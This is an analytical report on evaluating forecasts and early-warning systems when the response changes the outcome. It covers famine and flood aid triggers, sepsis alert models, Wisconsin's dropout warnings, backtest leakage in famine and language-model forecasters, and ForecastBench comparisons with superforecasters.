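The average gain at a forecast of 50% is 10 points. If both gains stayed the same at lower probabilities, acting at 20% would bring 7 points on average (0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 5). The agency could compare this with what the money would achieve elsewhere.

Researchers can fairly divide the villages by whether they flooded because cash doesn't affect flooding. In a trial of hunger projections, aid could affect whether famine followed, so researchers would have to divide districts by something aid can't affect, such as rainfall.

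The unaided villages would also test the forecast, since between 40% and 60% of them should flood if the forecast is accurate. In a trial of hunger projections, the unaided districts would show what happens without aid, which the records of Worlds A and B lacked. One season would not be enough, because villages on the same river tend to flood together, and 200 of them may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent cases.

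Trials now being set up mostly compare forms of early aid. *Cash, Crops and Climate*, a randomised trial that followed drought triggers in Chad in April and May 2026, tests cash alone against cash with seeds. *Comparing single versus double lump sum anticipatory cash transfers for drought* (2026) is a plan for a trial in Afghanistan. These comparisons will help agencies design their programmes, but a trial in which everyone gets early aid can't show whether the agency should have acted.

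### Whether it is fair to hold back aid

The obvious objection to these designs is that researchers would withhold help from people in danger to learn something. The International Rescue Committee had no untreated group in Nigeria because the families were already eligible for cash after a disaster, and taking that away would have been unethical.

The objection is weaker when there isn't enough money for everyone, because some people will go without even if there is no trial. In Bangladesh in 2020, WFP reached by phone more than 14,000 households that it then did not pay, mainly because of which mobile-money account they had. A lottery among equally poor households would have been no less fair and produced better evidence. But if an agency can tell who needs help most, a lottery would divert aid from them to people who need it less.

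A trial can randomise when households receive aid, so that none is refused it. *What is the value of early response?* (Bossuroy et al., 2023) describes a planned trial across the Sahel with 4,000–4,500 households, all chosen before the first payment and all due the same total, worth 10–15% of a year's consumption. Even the late groups in Nepal and Bangladesh waited only one to two months, while WFP's usual cash after a flood often takes two to three.

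This reply has limits when people are close to famine. At the famine threshold of two deaths per 10,000 people per day, 60 people in a population of 10,000 die in a month. If a trial delays aid by a month, paying the survivors the same total doesn't justify the delay. Randomising the order in which districts get aid is easier to defend if trucks can reach only a few districts each week and nobody knows which district is worst off.

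Randomising near the trigger has a different justification. If an agency sets its trigger by the cost-loss rule, the expected benefit of acting at the trigger probability equals the cost. By the agency's own estimates, spending the money there does about as much good as keeping it for another crisis. The villagers would still rather have the cash, so the argument depends on the agency using what it saves to help somebody else.

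Evaluators can also compare areas just either side of the trigger without randomising, as they could with the IPC's 20% threshold. In Niger, a commune with an index 11% below its median qualifies for cash and one at 9% below does not. Officials can't easily manipulate a satellite index, but they can decide which qualifying communes to pay. The World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger* describes a decision to extend the response to the two communes with the lowest index values in the country. If only the worst communes get cash, there are no aided communes near the threshold to compare.

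Some triggers don't separate areas that get aid from areas that don't. The trigger on the Jamuna used a single gauging station, so it released money for the whole target area or for none of it. An evaluator would have to compare years when the river just reached the trigger with years when it just fell short, and the river was expected to reach the flow set for the first alert only about once in five years.

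## Warning systems in hospitals and schools

A hospital warning system can raise thousands of alarms a year, and most patients have recovered or died within weeks, whereas a flood trigger can go years without releasing money. The problem is otherwise much like the one in famine warning. A model flags someone as at risk, staff act, and the predicted harm may then not occur.

### Alerts that came after the doctors had acted

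Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of deaths in US hospitals. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

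*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with the 0.76–0.83 that Epic had reported. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. Alerts were most likely to help patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in good time, but these were only 183 (7%) of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

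Part of the gap between the two AUCs comes from how Epic defined the outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when they would recognise them.

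Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. For 77,582 stays at the same hospital, they noted when doctors first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

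| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the doctors' first order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. Researchers call this *label leakage* because information about the answer gets into the inputs.

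Part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47 would have happened without leakage, because any model would do worse earlier in a stay, when less is known about the patient. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not doctors' orders, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the drop in Epic's model may come from the harder task. Whatever the cause, neither model was useful at the point when a warning would have given doctors new information.

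An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had published evidence that the company's sepsis model benefits patients. But independent tests have mostly found its accuracy to be poor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a median warning time of zero minutes in two emergency departments. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65.

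### Asthma and pneumonia

Treatment can mislead a model even if all the model's inputs predate the treatment. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his co-authors described the best-known case in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which cut their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients.

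Suppose 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die with ordinary care, but they get intensive care, which cuts this to 8%. Among patients without asthma, who get ordinary care, 11% die. A model trained on these records will rate the asthma patients as safer, and it will pass any test on other records from the same hospitals. If the hospitals then rely on it and give asthma patients ordinary care, 12 more in every 100 of them will die.

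The training data are censored in the same way as the famine record. For patients with asthma they contain Y(1), the outcome with intensive care, and for the rest they contain Y(0), the outcome without it, but both appear only as "died" or "survived". If every asthma patient goes to intensive care, more records of the same kind would not help, because none would show what happens to asthma patients without intensive care (a failure of positivity). A model trained on hunger maps could likewise learn that drought is harmless in districts where agencies always respond to it.

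Unlike the radiotherapy model that van Amsterdam and colleagues imagined, this one would look worse once hospitals used it, because asthma patients would die more often than predicted. Those deaths would be the evidence of the error, but the researchers caught it before hospitals used the model because they could read its rules. A more accurate neural network trained on the same data had probably learned the same error, and they decided not to use it on patients.

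### A better model with the same kind of label

Epic released a second version in 2022, trained partly on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits and stays in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC was 0.82–0.92, compared with 0.65–0.84 for the original. The AUC was still 0.80–0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first order, so the first version's worst fault has largely gone.

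False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients later developed sepsis. To find one patient who would develop it within 12 hours, staff would have to check 21–35 alerts. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied from a score of 14 in one health system to 37 in another, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold.

The outcome in this study still depends on what doctors do. A patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors have ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient's organs have deteriorated. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have had neither, the alert can help bring about the outcome it predicted. If the antibiotics work before any organ deteriorates, the alert counts as false. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated does not count as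 a case.

Wong, Currey and colleagues raise the first of these problems and note that recorded sepsis rates did not change when the new version arrived. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so the comparison can't show how alerts in general affect the labels. During the test, doctors saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently. If seeing an alert made a patient more likely to be labelled as having sepsis, this would have favoured the new version, though probably not by enough to explain its lead.

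Even the time when a patient meets the standard definition of sepsis may be the wrong target for a model to predict. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the standard definition. A model could therefore predict sepsis several hours before its formal onset and still raise the alarm later than a careful doctor would have started treatment.

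### Whether alerts save lives

None of these accuracy tests measured deaths. The most cited evidence on deaths concerns TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, developed at Johns Hopkins University. Its developers monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals and in 2022 reported on 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

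The study compared quick and slow responses among patients who all had alerts. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the case is obvious and tests are already under way, or slowly because the symptoms are confusing and the ward is full. Patients in the first situation might do better than those in the second even without an alert. Comparing districts that donors helped quickly with districts they helped late would have the same problem.

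Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how large a gap this can create. They took emergency records from two other health systems and gave each patient an imaginary alert at a random time. They then put 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above a certain level into a "study" group, and everyone else with sepsis into a "control" group. In one health system, 3.3% of the study group and 6.4% of the control group died, compared with 3.6% and 5.1% in the other. The alerts were imaginary, so they could not have caused these differences. Doctors tend to measure lactate when they already suspect sepsis, and the gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for whether a result existed.

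Two of these critics had founded a company that makes sepsis software, but their argument does not depend on trusting them. It proves that a comparison like this can show a gap in deaths even when the software has no effect on them, but not that the TREWS result arose that way. The developers replied that adjusting for signs of care already under way made no substantive difference. That answers the specific charge about lactate, but it can't rule out differences that no one recorded, such as how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) still cites the study as a trial that showed reduced mortality, although nobody had assigned patients or alerts at random.

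Much of the other evidence is no stronger. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, found 36 before-and-after studies of sepsis tools that had no separate comparison group. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, included 11 studies, but only three looked at what happened to care or patients in practice. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60% in the comparison group. Faster antibiotics are a sensible surrogate for survival, but the alert could also have led staff to give antibiotics to people who didn't need them.

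Hospitals can randomise warnings more easily than aid agencies can. Schuler and colleagues point out that the software can run for every patient while the hospital suppresses the alerts in the comparison group. Those patients still get whatever care their doctors think they need, so their outcomes show what happens without the alert rather than without treatment, which is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to use the alert.

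According to Critical Care Reviews, the SCREEN trial used this design in five Saudi hospitals. Its alerts came from a short checklist of vital signs, not a trained model. Every ward began with hidden alerts and switched to visible ones at a randomly chosen time. Each group had about 30,000 patients, but according to Sensible Medicine, most patients with hidden alerts came in 2019 and early 2020, and most with visible alerts came in late 2020 and early 2021. The COVID-19 pandemic began between these periods. After adjustment for time, visible alerts reduced the death rate among all patients by about half a percentage point, according to a reader's comment at Sensible Medicine. This is better evidence than the TREWS comparison if the adjustment adequately accounted for the pandemic. Taken together, randomised studies of sepsis screening have not yet shown a clear benefit.

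### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil to estimate their chance of finishing high school on time. Staff could log in to see the score and a label of low, moderate or high risk. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 pupils whom the system had scored in eighth grade, around age 13.

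The system ranked pupils well. About 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. But its scores were far too low. White pupils with a score of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. Non-White pupils with the same graduation rate had scores of around 60%, so a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White pupils first, although both groups were equally at risk.

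Nobody knows how much of the apparent pessimism in famine projections is due to aid that worked. In Wisconsin, the cut-off between risk labels helps to answer the equivalent question about help for pupils. The department labelled pupils high-risk if their score plus a margin, 0.03 for nearly everyone, fell below 0.785. With that margin, a pupil who scored 0.754 was high-risk and one who scored 0.756 was moderate-risk, though their prospects were practically identical. If the label led schools to give effective help, graduation rates should be higher just below the cut-off than just above it.

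Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*. They fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cut-off, using only pupils within 0.01 of it, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. This method is more reliable here than it would be at the IPC's 20% threshold, because a statewide formula produced the scores.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
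|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain of five points would be impressive, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the labels may have had no effect. Of the 215,000 pupils, fewer than 1% were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to help estimate the labels' effect. A study would need about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, and more than 20 times as many for an effect of two points.

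The estimate is still precise enough to show that most of the pessimism must have been error. Even an effect of 11.6 points could explain only a quarter of the gap between a score of 35% and a graduation rate of 80%. Help might have done more for pupils further below the cut-off, but it is very unlikely to have raised their graduation rate by 45 points.

Comparing pupils across the cut-off also can't show why the effect was small, if it was. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department did not tell schools how to respond to a score and did not systematically record what they did. The main analysis included only the districts that logged in, about two-thirds each year, but a login doesn't show that a school helped any pupils. If counsellors went by the score and ignored the label, pupils on both sides of the cut-off would have received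 the same help, and the comparison would have missed any benefit. Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test for effects of this kind and again could not rule out an effect of zero.

Randomised trials elsewhere were also discouraging. Perdomo and colleagues summarise one with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools assigned to use a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. The schools found the system hard to put into practice.

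Perdomo and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin hardly needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, then took the 11% of pupils whom each rated most at risk. On-time graduation was 61% in the first group and 68% in the second. If help adds five points to any pupil's chance of graduating, it produces 50 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils in either group. But their conclusion depends on help adding the same number of points for everyone. If help prevents one in eight dropouts, it produces about 49 extra graduates per 1,000 in the first group and 40 in the second, which makes the individual scores worth having. Targeting by school would also miss struggling pupils in good schools.

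### What more data can fix

Evaluators with thousands of outcomes can discard most of their data and still learn something. Kamran and colleagues discarded every prediction made after doctors had acted and had enough left to show that the first Epic model was no better than chance. Evaluators of famine warnings might have only a handful of cases left if they kept only the warnings that came before anyone had begun to respond, or only the districts very close to a threshold.

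Hospitals could also run trials large enough to measure deaths. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, about 10% of sepsis patients died in hospital. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 27,000 people with sepsis to detect a fall to 9%, and one that randomised whole wards would need more. The MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland recorded 1,850 cases in about a year, so 15 similar hospitals could supply 27,000 in a year. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second Epic model.

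Schools have many cases to evaluate, but the outcomes arrive slowly because a pupil scored in eighth grade graduates nearly five years later. The department trained its eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on pupils who were in that grade between 2011 and 2016. By the time evaluators know whether a warning was right, the model that issued it is several versions old.

More cases don't correct a label that records doctors' decisions as well as the patient's illness, and they can't replace a record of how people responded to a warning. Wisconsin has scores and graduation results for hundreds of thousands of pupils, but nobody can say what a school did for any of them because of a warning.

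A trial that shows alerts to doctors on some wards and hides them on others avoids part of this difficulty. If fewer patients die on the wards where doctors see the alerts, the alerts are saving lives, even if nobody can tell which alerts were correct.

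## Testing prediction models on past events

Food crises are rarer than cases of sepsis and take longer to unfold, so people who build models to forecast them usually run a *backtest*, which is a test of the model on past crises.

The developer picks a date in the past, such as February 2019, and trains the model only on information that was available by then. The model forecasts conditions for June 2019, and the developer compares the forecasts with the June assessments. The developer moves the date forward by four months, adds the new data to the training set and repeats the test. The developer must also choose the model's settings using only earlier data. A developer who tries 50 versions and reports the one that did best in 2019 has used the 2019 assessments to choose the model, even if no version was trained on them.

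### Famine models from 2019 to 2024

Lentz, Michelson and colleagues (2019), in *A data-driven approach improves food insecurity crisis prediction*, trained a model on data from Malawi for 2010–2011 and tested it on 2013. Using food prices, rainfall, geography and demographics, the model correctly identified 83–99% of the most food-insecure clusters of villages, depending on the measure of food security, compared with 0–10% for the prevailing approach. The gap is large, but it comes from one country and one test year. The percentages are also a form of recall, so they do not reflect how many villages the model wrongly flagged.

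*Predicting Food Crises 2020*, a World Bank study by Andree, Chamorro and colleagues (2020), used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, to forecast whether districts in 21 countries would be in Phase 3 or worse. The model used data on rainfall, vegetation, conflict and food prices. They found that it compared favourably with expert outlooks, particularly at longer horizons. According to the World Bank's *Modeling food crises*, the model forecast 12 months ahead and left out past phases so that it could run where there was no recent assessment. Users could also set how heavily a missed crisis counted relative to a false alarm, much as in the cost-loss rule. There were almost no famines to train the model on. Only 28 of the 40,952 phases in the data are Phase 5, according to the IHSN catalogue entry *IPC Phase as classified by FEWS NET*.

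*Reading between the lines*, by Balashankar, Zimmer and colleagues, describes a later model that tracked nearly 170 risk-related terms in more than 11 million news articles. The researchers report 46% higher accuracy than existing systems in 37 countries, up to 12 months ahead. After reports of a crop pest in Yambio, South Sudan, the model gave three months' notice of a move into Phase 3, compared with one month from a satellite index of vegetation. The example shows how news could help, but the researchers chose it knowing how it turned out.

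In *Predicting Food-Security Crises in the Horn of Africa Using Machine Learning*, Busker, van den Hurk and colleagues (2024) reported their results more usefully, by counting how many new crises their model predicted. They trained it on 2009–2019 data from Kenya, Somalia and Ethiopia, with 20 kinds of input including drought, locusts, prices, conflict and past phases, and tested it on 2019–2022. With forecasts up to three months ahead, the model predicted 20% of the 96 crisis onsets in herding areas, 20–50% of the 22 in areas that mix herding and farming, and none of the 35 in crop-farming areas.

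In herding areas, the model raised false alarms in only about 5% of the cases where no crisis began. With 82 areas and about three assessments a year for three years, that is roughly 32 false alarms, compared with 19 onsets the model caught. Most of its warnings of a new crisis were therefore probably wrong.

FEWS NET's outlooks predicted onsets about as well as the model in herding and mixed areas, but gave more false alarms. In crop-farming areas they were clearly better, predicting roughly 25–65% of onsets up to three months ahead. Busker and colleagues caution that the test period was short.

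The model's worst failure was in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where war broke out in November 2020. Its conflict data showed the fighting three months before the crisis appeared on FEWS NET's maps, but the model did not forecast the crisis. Its training data included no war of that size. Dave English, an engineer at FEWS NET, raises the same problem in Button's *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (2026), asking how a global model could have allowed for the war in Ukraine, when major exporters of wheat and fertiliser stopped shipping. A backtest can show how well a model predicts the effects of a new kind of shock only if such a shock happened during the test period.

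### The models of 2026

The Food Security Portal's *Predicting Food Crisis*, updated in July 2026, describes a 52-country model from the International Food Policy Research Institute and its partners. They trained it on data from the three years before 2025 and tested it on 2025. Three months ahead, it predicted 87% of cases of Phase 3 or worse, and about 70% of its warnings were correct.

These numbers look far better than Busker and colleagues' 20%, but they include places that were already in crisis, which are much easier to predict. The portal also gives the model an F₂ score of 0.83–0.84. F₂ combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight. If half of all areas were in crisis, a forecaster who warned about every area would have 100% recall and 50% precision, and would score 0.83.

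*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, November 2026) uses IPC data in which the typical share is about half. It is the broadest study so far, with data from 80 countries for 2007–2024, and it forecasts both IPC and FEWS NET phases three, six and nine months ahead.

All their models beat the persistence baseline. In areas where conditions changed during the study, the best one had a Brier score of 0.16 for IPC phases and 0.14 for FEWS NET's, where lower is better. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the Brier score puts persistence at a disadvantage because persistence predicts only yes or no, not a probability. If persistence is wrong 20% of the time, its Brier score is 0.20. Changing every "yes" to 80% and every "no" to 20% would lower that to 0.16 without adding any information. The models also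 had better F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, but the gain was smaller for FEWS NET's phases. Some of these F1 scores also relied on a cut-off chosen for each country from the test data.

Machefer and colleagues also tried to forecast moves into crisis and cases of Phase 4 or worse. Both were too rare for the models to predict well, making up less than 5% of cases in half of the test periods. They therefore concentrated on predicting whether an area will be in crisis, which is less useful for early warning than predicting whether a new crisis will begin.

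Neither of these 2026 evaluations compares its model with FEWS NET's projections, so the evidence on whether models or analysts forecast better still comes mainly from the older studies. Even a direct comparison can favour the model unfairly. FEWS NET's analysts allow for planned aid, but a model trained on past phases also learns the usual effect of aid that donors add later. If extra aid often arrives, the model will match the later maps more closely than the analysts' projections do, even if it is no better than the analysts at predicting the effects of drought.

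### Learning that drought is safe

The phases in the training data describe conditions after aid has arrived, so a model can make the same mistake about drought that the pneumonia model made about asthma. In an invented example, 100 severe droughts are split evenly between districts that donors fund well and districts they neglect. Without aid, 40 of the 50 droughts in each group would lead to a crisis. Aid prevents 35 of those crises in the well-funded districts and none in the neglected ones.

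| Districts in severe drought | Crises without aid | Crises recorded | Risk the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 10% |
| Neglected | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% |

The model learns to treat a severe drought in a well-funded district as fairly safe. It can do this without any data on aid, because a district's country or past phases may indicate where donors are generous. Busker and colleagues included country names in their model partly to account for differences such as drought policies.

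A backtest won't reveal the problem if funding was the same in the test years, because the forecasts of 10% and 80% will be perfectly calibrated. A rival model that forecasts 80% for both groups, the correct risk without aid, will score much worse.

Then donors cut funding everywhere. Of the next 50 severe droughts in the districts that used to be well funded, 40 lead to a crisis, but the model predicts only 5 crises, so the ranking by Brier score reverses.

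| Forecaster | Brier score before the cut | Brier score after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the record (10% and 80%) | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| Rival that forecasts the risk without aid (80% for both) | 0.37 | 0.16 |

An agency that chose its forecaster by backtest would have picked the wrong one. It might also send its remaining money to the neglected districts, believing the others were safe. Retraining would correct the model only after some of the crises had happened and been recorded. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that the US aid cuts that interrupted FEWS NET also badly damaged the IPC's ability to gather data. The same cuts can therefore make a model's forecasts wrong and remove the assessments needed to correct them.

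Aid can also distort estimates of what causes hunger. Machefer and colleagues estimate that a severe rainfall deficit raises the chance of a crisis three months later by 1.9 percentage points. Their estimate includes the effect of any aid that the drought attracts, so the effect of drought without aid could be much larger. Busker and colleagues found that hunger fell after some large conflict events, such as the October 2017 bombings in Mogadishu. The large amount of aid Somalia was receiving that year may be part of the reason.

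Some physical measurements depend less on analysts' judgment than a phase does. Constenla-Villoslada, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency monitoring enables machine learning–based forecasting of acute child malnutrition*, predicted one of these, malnutrition among children. But these measurements, like phases, include the effects of any food aid.

### Information from the future

A backtest is also misleading if the model has information that nobody had on the forecast date. Machefer and colleagues filled gaps in food prices by drawing a straight line between the nearest known values. If March's price is missing, the estimate depends partly on April's, so a forecast dated March contains a little information from April. They expect the effect to be minor. One of Busker and colleagues' datasets, on soil moisture and evaporation, is updated only once a year, so a forecaster working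 at the time might not have had the latest values.

The problem is much worse for language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text. Suppose a researcher in 2026 asks one to estimate, as of September 2022, the chance of famine in Baidoa by the end of that year. The model's training text may include reports that no famine classification followed. If it gives a low probability, it will seem more accurate than the analysts who projected famine, although it may only be repeating the outcome after aid arrived. Instructing the model to ignore later events doesn't reliably solve this, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026).

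Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a model may still contain information about later events. They tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. It normally gave no date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, but when they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it described the leaders' meeting on 15 November. This suggests that its training data extended past the official cutoff but does not prove it, because the press was already discussing a possible visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

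A model tested on past events may find the answer if it can search the web, even when the search is limited to earlier dates, because web pages often change without getting a new date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January–September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

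Even correctly dated pages can give a forecasting model hints about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American elections, though the attack on the US Capitol happened in 2021.

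The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes that question, the answer must be no, because a backtest needs questions with known answers and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset had settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. A question written today about whether a district will have a famine before 2035 would have the same flaw if it were used in a backtest before then, since only a "yes" could be known by that time.

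Questions written from old news stories have another bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One question in such a dataset was whether somebody would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand. Even simple classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that dataset correctly.

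A language model's training data may also include human forecasters' predictions. If the model's famine forecasts match FEWS NET's, it may be as skilled as the analysts, or it may be repeating their forecasts.

### Safeguards and their limits

Paleka and colleagues suggest testing a model only on events from at least a few months after its stated training cutoff, or only on events after its release, provided that nobody has since added newer facts to its instructions. This should keep the outcomes out of the training data. But a model released in June 2026 would have only one full FEWS NET assessment to predict by December, the one in October. Collecting a dozen would take about four years, and the model would be obsolete by then. The test also still scores forecasts against outcomes recorded after aid was delivered.

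Developers can freeze an archive of web pages and datasets as they stood on each date and let the model use nothing else. They also need an old or very simple search tool, so that later events don't affect the ranking, though this may find less useful material. Just removing pages that were later updated can make the test too easy, because the original versions might have contained misleading evidence. A frozen archive also can't remove what a language model learned in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes checking the date of every claim in the model's stated reasons, but a model could still be influenced by something it doesn't mention.

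**Scoring only onsets** stops a model from getting credit for predicting that existing crises will continue, but it leaves few cases, and they are often related. Busker and colleagues had 153 onsets, many of them during one long drought, so they provide less evidence than 153 separate crises would. A model that predicted severe drought everywhere could score very well in such a period by luck. Aid also changes which onsets are recorded. In the drought example above, a forecaster who correctly predicted all 80 crises that would occur without aid would appear to have raised 35 false alarms. Slow droughts that donors can see coming are probably the easiest crises to prevent, so the recorded onsets may include too many sudden ones.

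A model that takes data on aid as an input can in principle learn that a drought is less dangerous when help arrives. Machefer and colleagues list no measure of aid among their inputs. Busker and colleagues used the exclamation mark with which FEWS NET flags areas that would be in a worse phase without aid. But when a forecast is made, only data on past aid are available, and the aid still to come may depend on the forecast.

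Aid data can mislead a model. Because aid goes to the hungriest places, a model may learn to treat aid as a sign of hunger. If someone then sets aid to zero to simulate a funding cut, the model may predict less hunger. If donors always send aid in a severe drought, positivity fails: the data include no severe droughts without aid, so the model can't learn the true effect of aid in those droughts.

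Developers could instead try to correct the outcomes before training by raising every area with an exclamation mark by one phase, so that "Stressed!" would count as Phase 3. The corrected phase would be closer to the outcome without aid, but it would rely on FEWS NET's analysts to judge how much difference the aid made. It could also miss the effect of aid from earlier months that had let families pay off debts or buy seed. And more than a quarter of the assessments in the World Bank's data don't record whether the area had an exclamation mark.

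## AI forecasts scored on future and simulated events

Testing a model on future events avoids the leakage that spoils backtests, because the model can't have read about an event that hasn't happened. But only some questions are suitable. The answer has to arrive before the model becomes obsolete, be clear enough that two people checking it would agree, and not depend on the forecast. "Will the IPC classify Baidoa as in famine by June?" meets the first two conditions, but it fails the third if donors act on the forecast.

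For yes-or-no questions, evaluators mostly use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, one who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.16 by saying so and 0.20 by saying 100%. But the penalty for misjudging rare events is small. Saying 5% when the true chance is 1% worsens the expected score by 0.0016, the same as saying 54% when the true chance is 50%. If an agency acts whenever the chance is above 3%, the first error leads it to act needlessly, while the second doesn't change its decision.

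### AI systems against the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which ranks AI systems alongside *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software writes from templates and public databases of armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. The other half comes from "market" questions, taken from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. ForecastBench collects new questions and answers every night, according to Epoch AI. Scores start to arrive after 14 days, and a new entrant joins the main ranking after 50 days (Forecasting Research Institute, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*).

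AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected parity in late 2026. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system, which combines several models with a search for recent news, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

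The human side of this comparison is weak. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, on different questions, and the institute adjusts statistically for how hard each set of questions was. Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects in its reply, *Not So Fast*, that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

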